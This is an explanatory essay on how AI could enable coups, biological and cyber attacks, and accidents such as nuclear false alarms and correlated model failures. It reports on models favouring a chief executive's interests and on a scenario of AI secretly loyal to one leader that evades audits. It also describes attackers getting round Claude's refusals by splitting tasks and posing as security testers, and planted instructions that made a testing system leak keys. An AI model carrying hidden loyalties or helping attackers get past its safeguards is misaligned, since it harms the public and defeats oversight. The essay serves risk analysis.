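Civilian officials can refuse orders too. In October 1973, in what became known as the Saturday Night Massacre, Richard Nixon ordered the attorney general to fire the prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. The attorney general resigned instead, and so did his deputy. The next official in line carried out the order, but the refusals helped cause an outcry that made it much harder for Nixon to end the investigation.

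Some soldiers refuse to join a coup on principle, but many are trying to guess which side will win, because backing the loser can mean prison or death. Either motive makes a coup risky for whoever starts it. Suppose, for illustration, that a coup needs ten commanders and each has a 70% chance of going along. If they decided independently, all ten would cooperate about 3% of the time. If AI replaced eight of them, the chance would rise to 49%. Real commanders watch one another, so the difference would probably be smaller, but replacing even some of them could help a plotter a great deal.

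### AI soldiers and officials loyal to one leader

The most direct way to remove this obstacle is to fill the army and the civil service with AI that obeys one person. The state would have to give these systems a lot of authority, but the rest of society would not need to use AI.

A leader could get such a force without announcing any plan to seize power. In one of Forethought's scenarios, military officials buy AI-controlled robots during a crisis with a rival country. The head of state, as commander-in-chief, insists on the robots' obedience. The developers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody settles which comes first when the two conflict, so in some situations the robots will obey an illegal order. An AI may also be easier to fool than a human officer, because it usually knows less about recent events and someone could give it false reports of them.

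Current models already seem to favour the person they report to. *Loyalty Capture* (2026) ran 5,757 trials in which eight leading models advised a fictional company on investments that would cost money now and pay off later. The models favoured the chief executive's personal incentives, even at the company's expense. The study measured what the models recommended, not why, and giving bad investment advice is very different from firing on a crowd. Still, the results suggest that a bias towards the boss can appear without anyone deliberately building it in.

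The United States is trying to speed up its military's adoption of drones and robots. In September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the military's scattered drone programmes under a single four-star headquarters. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a memo of November 30 set October 1, 2027 as the date for the command to begin operating. Such a command needs authorisation from Congress, but the two officials running the project wrote that the defense secretary could delegate "available authorities as necessary" if Congress passed no legislation.

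This is weak evidence that the US will soon have forces that can't refuse orders. An unmanned drone may still have a human operator, who can disobey. According to the memo, part of the command's mission is to build and sustain equipment, so it may supply drones to other units more than it directs them. If it did direct them, one commander would control a large force. That could make a coup easier, because coups have been difficult in large part because separate units had to agree. Forethought recommends that no single person control enough autonomous weapons to stage a coup. One way to do this would be to keep small groups of them under separate junior officers.

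The Pentagon and Anthropic disputed who may set limits on what military AI does. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). By February 2026, the armed forces and other security agencies were using Claude for intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations. Anthropic would not allow two uses, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, but the Pentagon demanded that it permit any lawful use.

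Anthropic's chief executive refused, objecting mainly that current models are too unreliable to run autonomous weapons (Amodei, 2026, *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*). But he also wrote that, without proper oversight, such weapons could not be relied on to show the judgement that professional troops show every day. The Alpha unit showed that judgement when it refused its orders in 1991.

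The condition on surveillance is also relevant to coups. American agencies can already buy records of people's movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Turning those records into a file on every possible opponent by hand would take an enormous staff, any of whom could object or talk to a journalist. Amodei warns that AI could compile such files automatically for the whole population.

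The Pentagon then barred Claude from its supply chain through two designations, each made under a separate legal power. A federal judge in San Francisco found one of them unlawful in August 2026. In September the D.C. Circuit appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The majority noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. Anthropic and the Pentagon had also disagreed over whether the contract allowed the military to use Claude in an operation already under way overseas.

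Forethought regards a supplier's power to veto dangerous uses as a protection against coups, while the court accepted that the same power could be a security risk. If a supplier can limit what military AI will do, a president will find that AI harder to misuse, but the armed forces will be more exposed to a supplier with plans of its own. Neither side in this case has been shown to want to seize power, and Anthropic accepts that operational decisions belong to the military.

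Slow adoption by the armed forces and the government would delay this route. But the average rate of adoption could be misleading, because a usurper might need only enough loyal machines to hold the capital and deter everyone else. The delay could also end suddenly if a war gave a leader a reason to deploy AI quickly and an excuse to skip the checks.

### Loyalties hidden in a model

A leader who could not openly demand personally loyal AI might have that loyalty built in secretly, so that the AI appeared to serve the institution that bought it while working for the leader. In another of Forethought's scenarios, set in 2030, the head of a centralised government project replaces his researchers with AI systems that answer only to him. He orders them to make every future system secretly loyal to him, and each generation passes the loyalty on to the next. Outside testers miss the loyalty because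 the project's technology is so far ahead of theirs. The military installs the models in drones, tanks and communication networks, and when the project's head sends robots to surround the White House, the generals cannot call them back.

Forethought judged in its 2025 report that secretly planting a loyalty in a prominent model would be very difficult, because it would take a lot of technical work by people who might object. Automated AI research would remove the need for many of those people. Detection already looks hard. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026), auditors who could not see inside deliberately compromised test models usually missed the loyalty, although checks of the training data reliably found the examples used to plant it. Those checks help only if auditors can see the data, and a chief executive with something to hide could refuse access, citing security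 or trade secrets.

Planting a secret loyalty in a model requires no adoption outside the company that builds it, but the loyalty can't give anyone control of a country until powerful institutions rely on the model. Slow adoption by those institutions would therefore delay the coup but not the sabotage. Auditors would have more time to find the loyalty, but it could also spread through more generations of models. Buying from several developers would also help, because one compromised supplier could control only part of the force. It would help much less if all the suppliers had used the same company's AI to design their systems.

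### Exclusive access to the strongest AI

In Forethought's remaining route, a few executives or officials have much stronger AI than anyone else and use it to gain power before other institutions adopt anything similar. A chief executive could cite productivity to demand unrestricted, unmonitored access to the company's best model, and a head of state could cite national security to demand the same. Many researchers now need access to these models for their work, but once AI does that work, the company could restrict access to a handful of people.

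A small group would still need some way to apply force. It could have AI design autonomous weapons and run the factories, so no human workers could report the group. It could also hack into robots and drones that the military already owns, or use AI to plan a more conventional coup or a gradual erosion of democracy.

Secret weapons would need factories, an obstacle that human plotters share with an escaped AI. Hacking depends on earlier adoption by the military, because an army of people with rifles has little to hack. Forethought replies that a usurper may need to control only a fraction of the country's forces, as in earlier coups that used a few battalions. Such a coup would require less military automation, but it would still require some.

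Of these options, only planning a conventional coup could work if AI use were confined to one company. A brilliant AI adviser might identify wavering generals, find gaps in the constitution and write very effective propaganda. But the plotters would still depend on human supporters, whom AI was supposed to make unnecessary. Forethought says it is unclear how large an advantage AI will have over people in strategy and persuasion. Slow military adoption would do very little to delay this kind of coup, although it would delay one that relied on hacked robots.

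Stix and colleagues describe a related danger that can begin without anyone planning a coup. A company uses its AI internally to speed up its research and pulls far ahead of its competitors. It then accumulates economic and other power that nobody outside can see or restrain, which could disrupt democratic institutions gradually or abruptly. Stix and colleagues think most of the same concerns would apply if the company merged with a government project.

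A company probably couldn't gain that much economic power without people noticing. Forethought mentions, but does not analyse in detail, the possibility that a company with a monopoly could outgrow the state. If a company produced 1% of a country's output and grew by 50% a year while the rest of the economy grew by 3%, it would produce as much as everyone else combined after about 12 years, perhaps without breaking any law. But it would need a vast number of customers, so this version requires wide use and would not be secret. A company could hide mostly capabilities, such as weapon designs and knowledge of flaws in other people's software, and it would eventually have to act in the open to turn those into control of a country.

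### Rivals, courts and leaks

Competition between AI companies is probably the best reason to doubt that a few people will have sole access to the strongest AI. Before 2020, only four groups had trained models that were among the most expensive of their time, and more than twenty have done so since. According to a 2023 Epoch AI estimate cited by Forethought, the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance falls about threefold each year. Developers with less money can therefore often match a leading model within a year or two.

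A year or two could be too long for rivals to catch up if AI research sped up dramatically. Davidson estimates a 40% chance that better software alone would produce three years of progress, at the recent rate, in the first four months after AI fully automates AI research. A rival four months behind would then face a gap like the one between GPT-2 and ChatGPT. This is one researcher's estimate about an event that hasn't happened. A government could also end the competition by centralising AI development in one national project. A US congressional commission has called for a Manhattan Project for AI, though such a programme would not have to merge the companies.

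Courts can restrain a leader who still wants to appear lawful. In the Anthropic case, one court ruled against the government and another ruled for it, about seven months after the Pentagon made its demands. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full appeals court to rehear the case, because it has overturned rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Litigation at this pace may slow a gradual seizure of power, but it would be far too slow to stop a coup that lasted a weekend. Courts also have no troops and rely on officials to carry out their rulings, and AI officials loyal to the president might not do so.

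Secrets are hard to keep in a company with a large staff. During the same dispute, someone leaked an internal Anthropic post to the press within a week of it being written. A plan to take over the country would presumably give employees a much stronger reason to talk. But this protection weakens as AI replaces those employees. Forethought suggests configuring the AI to alert independent outsiders if anyone asks it to help with a coup, though whoever controlled its training could try to remove that safeguard first.

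## How many users does a catastrophic attack need?

A coup can fail because soldiers refuse to join it, but a terrorist or hacker needs very few people to cooperate, and sometimes none. Kapoor and Narayanan therefore do not rely on slow diffusion to prevent misuse.

Kapoor and Narayanan look instead at the balance between attack and defence. Their 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute gives the example of programs that search automatically for security flaws. For years these have found flaws on a scale no human could match, and anyone could download them. Defenders used them to make software safer, helped by having better access to the systems they were testing. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that such transitions can be painful, noting that in the early years of the web, 15-year-olds could knock leading shopping sites and search engines offline.

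This is fairly encouraging for cybersecurity but less so for biology, where defenders are much slower. A software company can send a fix to millions of computers overnight. Scientists published the genome of the Covid-19 virus in January 2020, and it took almost eleven months for a Western country to authorise a vaccine, even though that was very fast by past standards.

### What stands between information and a biological attack

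An attacker who learns from a model how to make a biological weapon would still have to get materials and specialised equipment, and would need enough practical skill to succeed.

An attacker must get past every one of these barriers, so the chances multiply. Suppose, for illustration, that there are four barriers and the attacker has a 20% chance of getting past each. The chance of getting past all four is 0.16%. If AI raised the chance at one barrier to 80%, the overall chance would rise fourfold but still be only 0.64%. If AI raised it to 80% at all four, the overall chance would be 41%. The risk therefore depends heavily on whether AI helps only with information or with the practical work as well.

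The practical part is often called tacit knowledge, which people learn through experience and find hard to write down. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, written for the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) argue that people rely too much on this barrier for reassurance. They point out that the term covers very different skills, and estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques within days under supervision, or within weeks alone, but needs years to learn to diagnose a failure that nobody has documented. American universities awarded 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022, so the basic skills are not rare. In their view, the simplest kinds of biological misuse require only these basic skills.

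Some of these skills are probably easy to learn, but students usually learn them in a working laboratory, from people who can recognize a failed experiment. Someone planning an attack would have to learn them in secret and then carry out a long series of steps in which one mistake could ruin the attempt.

### Aum Shinrikyo and the anthrax letters

The Japanese doomsday cult Aum Shinrikyo tried to make biological weapons in the early 1990s. It had thousands of members, a lot of money, its own laboratories and several trained scientists. In 1993 its members sprayed anthrax bacteria from the roof of a building in Tokyo, but the strain was harmless and nobody caught the disease. The cult did more damage with the nerve gas sarin, killing at least 13 people and injuring thousands in an attack on the Tokyo subway in March 1995.

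In September and October 2001, somebody posted letters containing anthrax to American news organisations and two US senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at the US Army's biodefence laboratory, had acted alone. Ivins killed himself in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him, and a National Academy of Sciences review later found that the scientific evidence alone was not enough to establish where the anthrax came from. If the FBI was right, the attacker's job gave him the skill, equipment and material he needed.

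A model would have added little to what an anthrax specialist already knew. It might have helped Aum much more, since a competent adviser could have warned the cult that its bacteria were harmless. These cases suggest that AI most increases the danger from groups with money, time and some training but not quite enough expertise. Such groups seem to be very rare, but two cases are far too few to estimate how rare, or how often a better-advised group would have succeeded.

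### Do AI models help novices in the laboratory?

Researchers have tried to measure "uplift", the extra success people have with AI compared with the internet alone. Participants in the earliest trials mostly wrote plans. OpenAI tested GPT-4 on 50 experts and 50 students in 2024 and found at most a mild uplift, according to a comparison of such studies in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026).

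Laboratory trials are slower and more expensive, and the first ones were tiny. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) tested ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory, none of whom had worked in a biology laboratory, on a harmless exercise with bacteria. Five had an AI model and five had only the internet. The AI group did somewhat better, but with groups this small the difference could easily have been luck.

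Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger trial, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They gave 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, eight weeks to complete five tasks. The tasks used a harmless virus to model the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. About half of the participants, chosen at random, could use the internet and the leading models of mid-2025 without their usual safety filters. The others had only the internet.

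Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 who had the internet but no AI (6.6%). The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% of the AI group and 55.3% of the internet group succeeded. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% credible interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have made success anywhere from about a quarter less likely to more than twice as likely.

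The trial is better evidence that AI did not greatly improve novices' abilities than that it had no effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish the core tasks. Because so few people in either group finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

It is also hard to say whether a real attacker would do better or worse than the participants. The organisers supplied the laboratory and materials, which an attacker would have to obtain. But participants had at most 156 hours of laboratory time and could not study between sessions, while a determined attacker could work for years.

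AI helps novices far more with work they can do at a desk. Zhang (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices up to 13 hours for difficult biology problems and found that those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. The novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. The models alone often did better than the novices using them, so the novices were held back partly by not knowing how to use the models well.

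Novices' lack of manual skill explains only part of the gap between desk and laboratory, according to *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026). The paper re-examines the conversations and notebooks from Hong and colleagues' trial for a task in which participants had to choose the right components and method before starting the laboratory work. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right components, of whom only 12 completed the task. But many of the 56 had also requested wrong components and then used them. Only 29 people had used a combination and a method that could have worked.

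The success rate for the hands-on part could therefore have been as high as 41%, rather than 21%. The true figure for novices is probably lower, since people who made the right choices may also have worked more carefully. But bad advice from the models clearly held some people back, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer made several of those mistakes.

The UK's AI Security Institute had already reported larger benefits from AI in 2025. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports that non-experts using AI were almost five times as likely to write a feasible plan for recreating a virus as those using only the internet. The institute also found that novices could succeed at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help, and that models were better than PhD-level experts at helping them troubleshoot. This is more worrying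 than another high score on a written test, because troubleshooting is where inexperience should hurt most.

Novices may be the wrong people to study. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, suggests that people with basic university training in biology may gain more than novices, because they can ask more precise questions and recognise a bad answer. Jia and colleagues' figures show that there are also many such people. Half of Hong and colleagues' participants came from biological fields, but the trial excluded anyone with more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques, so it could not show how much AI helps people with more experience.

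It is unclear how much a given uplift would raise the risk of an outbreak. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters estimated that a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely if a future repeat of the trial found that AI made novices five times as successful. This is guesswork, though the forecasters had seen the trial's results. The smaller increase in risk makes sense if other barriers would still stop most novices, and if trained people and laboratory accidents already account for much of the risk.

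### One attacker and many computers

In November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a program that copied itself from one computer to another. Morris apparently did not intend any damage, but the program copied itself so often that machines became very slow. A common but rough estimate is that it infected 6,000 of the 60,000 computers then on the internet.

The Morris worm needed only one attacker, but it also needed thousands of connected computers with the same flaws. A cyberattack therefore depends on its victims having adopted computers, which they did long ago, rather than AI. An attacker can use AI against a hospital that has never bought an AI product, because the hospital still keeps its patient records on a network.

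AI reduces the number of skilled people an attack requires. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a group, probably sponsored by the Chinese state, that used Claude to attack about thirty companies and government agencies in September 2025. The group broke into a few of them. People chose the targets and made perhaps four to six important decisions in each attack, while Claude did 80 to 90% of the work. Claude also made false claims, such as reporting passwords that did not exist and describing public information as secret, so the attackers could not leave it to run unsupervised.

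Within a year, much smaller groups were working in a similar way. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers attacks the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. A single French-speaking activist broke into the websites of European political organisations and took about 140,000 records, some including people's political opinions. Criminals who had compromised one software supplier extracted data belonging to roughly 200 of its customers, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. Another group, which included at least two undergraduates at a Chinese university, targeted around fifty organisations and had agents looking for new security flaws around the clock.

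Anthropic concludes that sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers. These cases support that, but the company chose them because they were unusual, and it can see only what people do with its own models. It probably missed attackers who ran a model on their own computers. It found no cyberattacks using its strongest models, so these cases show what people could do with weaker ones.

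Tests of stronger models suggest that attackers could do considerably more. *Quo Vadis?* (2026), citing the AI Security Institute's evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview, reports that advanced models can carry out complex attacks on simulated corporate networks, from initial reconnaissance to extensive control. Real companies may have staff watching for intruders, so the same attacks might fail against them. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported on an August letter from the technology industry whose signatories expected AI attacks to become more frequent and more complicated within months. They also said that AI was giving defenders new ways to fix weaknesses.

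Cryptography, the mathematics that keeps data secret and proves who sent a message, is the extreme case of few attackers and many targets. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described two attacks that researchers had found with Mythos Preview. One seriously weakened HAWK, a method for signing digital messages. The other was a new attack on a reduced version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither attack affected any system in use.

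On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced a more serious discovery. While testing unreleased models, they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the algorithms or publish their methods. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer American standards designed to resist quantum computers. Both companies now plan to move their systems to those standards by mid-2027, instead of several years from now.

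A single group that knew how to exploit such a weakness might be able to threaten almost everyone who relied on the affected method, even people who had never used AI. Since two companies found weaknesses separately, a third could probably do so too, and Anthropic and OpenAI point out that other countries have research laboratories. Secrecy may therefore give people time to replace the old methods, but nobody can know how much.

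### How a capability reaches an attacker

An attacker who wants to use a new capability needs access to a model that has it, and the simplest way to get access is to open an account. A public model may refuse to help with an attack, but the group behind the September 2025 attacks got round this by splitting the work into small, innocent-looking tasks and telling Claude that it was helping a security firm test its defences.

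A refusal also achieves little if another model will help. Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons* describes researchers who reached Claude through a third-party service that evaded Claude's regional restrictions. When Claude rejected a request, the service automatically passed it to a different company's model. The researchers may have meant no harm, since much biological research has both peaceful and harmful uses. But an attacker could use the same kind of service, and would then need only one capable model to answer.

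Attackers can also steal access. The French-speaking activist used stolen API keys, the codes that let a customer's software use a paid model, for a month. The activity appeared to come from the keys' real owners, who presumably also paid for it. A Russian-speaking criminal attacked roughly thirty AI companies in about four days and tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model, all of which failed. Stealing a model's weights would be harder than stealing a key but much more useful, because the thief could remove the model's safeguards and the developer could no longer cut off access.

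Attackers don't have to steal an open-weight model, because the developer publishes the weights and anyone with enough computing power can run and alter it. Kapoor and Narayanan put the gap between the most advanced models and publicly available ones at a few months at most. They assert this without measuring it, and a model that is a few months behind on general tests could be further behind in biology or hacking. Still, if they are roughly right, a company that keeps a dangerous model private delays attackers by only months.

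Developers can increase the risk gradually by comparing each new model only with what is already available. Each release can then add a little risk that looks acceptable while the total keeps growing, even though the comparison is a reasonable one to make. For its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the AI company Reflection ran a trial to test whether its new model helped novices plan a biological weapon more than Kimi K3, an existing Chinese model, did. The trial was too small to be statistically significant and involved no laboratory work, so it would have been a poor way to detect a small increase in risk.

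Companies may also struggle to restrict specialised biological AI tools, which predict protein structures or design new molecules. Some developers try to limit misuse by publishing only part of the information needed to reproduce a tool. *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (AI Security Institute, 2026) describes a test of whether AI agents can fill in the rest. The institute expects the agents to improve, which would make partial secrecy less useful.

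Falling prices then bring a capability within reach of people with less money. Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. At that rate, an attack that needed $1 million of computing would need about $77,000 a year later, $5,900 after two years and $460 after three. A state could pay $1 million, a criminal gang $77,000 and almost anyone $460. This rate applies only to the AI, not to other expenses such as laboratory equipment.

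### From a damaging attack to a catastrophe

A few people can cause serious harm, as the subway attack and the anthrax letters showed. But those attacks together killed about 20 people, while Chin defines a catastrophe as at least several million deaths or a severe disruption of the global order. The case that a small group could do harm on that scale relies much more on inference.

If a biological attack uses a contagious disease, the number of deaths doesn't depend on the number of attackers, because the disease spreads by itself. Anthrax hardly ever spreads from person to person, so an attacker has to expose each victim. The influenza pandemic of 1918 killed tens of millions of people without any attacker. The 1977 influenza pandemic suggests that a small group can start a pandemic even by mistake.

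This evidence does not show that a small group could make a disease as deadly as the 1918 flu. The laboratory trials tested only some of the necessary skills, and no terrorist group has come close to making one. But almost all of the historical record predates AI that could advise attackers, so it may be a poor guide to the next decade. Few people want to kill indiscriminately on a vast scale, which may have protected people as much as the technical barriers have.

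If so, the number of serious attempts matters as well as the chance that each succeeds. Suppose, to use a made-up figure, that each attempt had a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophic pandemic. The chance of a catastrophe within 50 years would be about 5% with one attempt a year and 39% with ten. AI could therefore raise the risk considerably by encouraging more people to try, even if nearly all of them failed.

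Cyberattacks have cost far more money than biological attacks, but they too have fallen well short of catastrophe. In 2017 Russian military intelligence released NotPetya, a destructive program that spread from Ukraine to companies around the world. The White House estimated the damage at about $10 billion, but the attack had little effect on the world economy. In December 2015, hackers cut off electricity to roughly 230,000 customers in Ukraine. Engineers restored it within about six hours, partly by driving to substations and operating the switches by hand.

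A cyber catastrophe would probably require essential services to fail in many places at once and stay down for weeks. AI could help one group attack many targets simultaneously, which used to take a large organisation. But how long the power stays off also depends on how well electricity companies can manage without their computers. If they handed more of their work to AI and no longer employed people who could run the grid manually, the same attack would do much more harm. The attack would still need only a few AI users, but it might become catastrophic only if its victims also used AI widely.

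The collapse of a widely used form of encryption is a possible exception. Payments, software updates and government communications depend on encryption, so a few attackers could perhaps disrupt them worldwide without waiting for others to adopt AI. Nobody has demonstrated such an attack. The December announcement makes one easier to imagine but gives no sign that one is possible now.

### What slower adoption and restricted access would delay

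Slower adoption of AI by businesses would do very little to delay a biological attack. The attacker needs an account or a downloaded model, not a business that has adopted AI. Most working-age Americans already use generative AI, and almost anyone in a rich country who might attempt an attack can already get a fairly capable model.

Automated laboratories are the main exception. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* describes AI systems that have already planned and carried out physical experiments. If many commercial laboratories let customers order such experiments remotely without checking what they were making, an attacker might not need hands-on skill. Slow adoption of these services would preserve the need for that skill, which is one of the barriers that seem to have held novices back.

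Slower adoption would not delay most cyberattacks either, because the targets are already online. It would slightly reduce the number of new weak points, since every firm that uses AI has keys worth stealing and may run agents that an outsider can trick. The Russian-speaking criminal got into one AI company by planting instructions in a system the company used for testing, which then disclosed its keys. But defenders need AI too, and their slower adoption could easily outweigh this benefit.

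Restricting access delays attackers from getting the capability. The delay ends as soon as somebody finds a way past the safeguards, steals the model, or publishes the weights of one that is about as good. If an equivalent open-weight model appears eight months after a company decides to keep its own private, the decision gains at most eight months.

This delay could help defenders a lot if they know what to do. Anthropic and OpenAI expect to replace their vulnerable encryption within about seven months, and to finish their most critical systems sooner. A similar delay would help much less against a new disease, because expanding vaccine production and improving outbreak detection take years. Kapoor and Narayanan therefore prioritize resilience over limits on release. In biology, controls on materials and equipment may also last longer than controls on models, because physical goods can't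 be downloaded.

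## Which AI accidents need wide use, and which need one critical user?

Unlike terrorism, an accident can cause a catastrophe even when everyone involved is trying to avoid one. How much adoption an accident needs depends on where the AI is used and what relies on it. A single military command could start a war by acting on a mistaken AI warning. Other accidents become serious only when thousands of firms rely on the same model, or when many AI systems act on one another's output.

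### False alarms in a nuclear command

On November 9, 1979, screens at the headquarters of North American air defence showed a large Soviet missile attack. A training simulation had somehow got into the live warning system. Fighter planes took off, and so did the aircraft from which the president would direct a nuclear war. Officers checked with the satellite and radar stations that supplied the original data, found that none had detected a launch, and called off the alert after about six minutes.

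In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, told his superiors it was a false alarm. He knew the system was new, and he doubted that the Americans would start a nuclear war with only five missiles. The system had misidentified sunlight reflected off clouds as rocket engine flames.

Neither system used anything like modern AI. Both alarms ended harmlessly because somebody had a few minutes to think and a reason to doubt the computer. AI could take away either the time or the reason for doubt.

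A land-based missile takes about half an hour to fly between the United States and Russia, and after detection and briefings a leader might have only a few minutes to decide. Faster analysis by AI could lengthen that time, but commanders may instead use the speed to act sooner. In *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*, Kimball (2026) warns that a faster pace could endanger human oversight of the decisions and the plans behind them.

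Less obviously, a more accurate warning system could also make officers doubt its alarms too little. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of a real attack on any given day is one in a million. A warning system always detects a real attack, but also gives a false alarm once every 10,000 days, or about every 27 years. When the alarm sounds, the chance that the attack is real is only about 1%. An AI system with a tenth as many false alarms would raise that to 9%, so ten out of eleven alarms would still be false. But officers who had never seen it make a mistake might trust it far more than Petrov trusted his satellites.

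Officers who rely on AI might also have less to check a warning against. In 1979 the officers could compare the warning with the original data. That comparison becomes harder if a model combines satellite, radar and intelligence reports into a single estimate and nobody can follow how. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* warns of this kind of false confidence. It recommends that governments also examine the conventional sensors and platforms that feed into nuclear decisions, because an error could start in a system that isn't labelled nuclear.

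Governments have mostly addressed a different danger, an AI that launches weapons by itself. The United States, Britain and France endorsed human control in a joint document in 2022, and the American and Chinese presidents affirmed it in 2024, according to War on the Rocks. In November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Neither side has explained how this will work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

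None of this is binding. At a UN conference on December 4, 2026, the 75 countries committed to abolishing nuclear weapons called on the nuclear powers to keep their weapons under human control. All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the conference, according to *UN conference warns nuclear nations against AI use* (Lederer, 2026).

Even a binding promise to keep launch decisions in human hands would leave most of the false-alarm problem, because a president could still order a launch based on a mistaken AI warning. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a person who has to approve every AI decision tends to become a rubber stamp, or else loses out to a competitor with fewer checks. They were not writing about nuclear weapons, but a rule that requires only human approval seems especially likely to fail in this way when the president has six minutes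 to decide.

AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that the danger is smaller because the use of nuclear weapons will always come down to political decisions. That is a good reason to expect most false alarms to end as Petrov's did, since leaders have a strong incentive to look for another explanation. The argument is less reassuring during a crisis, when a real attack would seem plausible. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* suggests that leaders who know AI is risky might be more careful about using it for early warning, but adds that there is very little evidence about what militaries plan to do.

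If AI helps judge whether an attack is under way, a catastrophe would need only one user. There is still little evidence that it does. In March 2026, the commander of US nuclear forces called AI "integral" to the command's mission, but the passage Kimball quotes is about analysing large streams of data and does not show that AI has this role.

### One model behind many firms

Accidents caused by shared dependence on one model require many more users. For example, 100 firms might each have a 1% chance of a serious AI failure in a given year. They could use unrelated systems that fail independently, or they could all rely on one model and all fail when it does.

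| | Independent systems | One shared model |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of firms failing per year | 1 | 1 |
| Chance that at least one firm fails | 63% | 1% |
| Chance that at least ten firms fail | about 1 in 13 million | 1% |
| Chance that all 100 fail | 1 in 10²⁰⁰ | 1% |

With the shared model, fewer firms have trouble in most years. The average is the same, so an insurer who looked only at how often each firm had trouble would see no difference. But if the firms were hospitals, society could cope much more easily with one closing every year than with all of them closing once a century.

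Real systems fall between these extremes. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) uses a standard formula for such cases. If N systems each have variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ, the variance of their average is σ² × ((1 − ρ)/N + ρ). Adding systems shrinks the first term in the brackets but not the second. With no correlation, the share of firms failing typically varies by about 1 percentage point for 100 firms and 0.1 points for 10,000. With a correlation of 0.1, it varies by 3.3 points for 100 firms and 3.1 points for 10,000.

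The best recent example of a shared failure involved ordinary software. On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update that crashed Windows computers, many of which crashed again whenever they restarted. CrowdStrike withdrew the update within 80 minutes, but it had already disabled about 8.5 million machines, and staff had to repair many by hand. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed operations. The insurer Parametrix estimated that the largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, lost $5.4 billion.

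The CrowdStrike outage affected 8.5 million machines, less than 1% of all Windows computers. It was serious because CrowdStrike's customers included so many airlines, banks and hospitals. A shared AI failure might therefore be serious even if most of the economy didn't use the same model, but many essential institutions would have to use it and have no quick way of working without it.

### Do different models make the same mistakes?

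Buying from different developers should help if their models fail in different ways. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of hundreds of models to multiple-choice questions. In a set of 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random guessing among the wrong answers. In a larger set of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often, but accurate models tended to make the same errors even when they came from different companies.

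Some of this agreement may come from the questions, since a tempting wrong answer can attract many models. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, corrected for how tempting each wrong answer was to other models. Across 38 models and ten tests, pairs still shared more errors than chance would explain. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the most agreement possible, the fifth of pairs whose writing had the most similar underlying patterns scored 0.167, while the least similar fifth scored 0.086. Choosing models whose underlying patterns differ might roughly halve the shared errors beyond chance, but whether two models come from different companies is a poor guide to whether their patterns differ.

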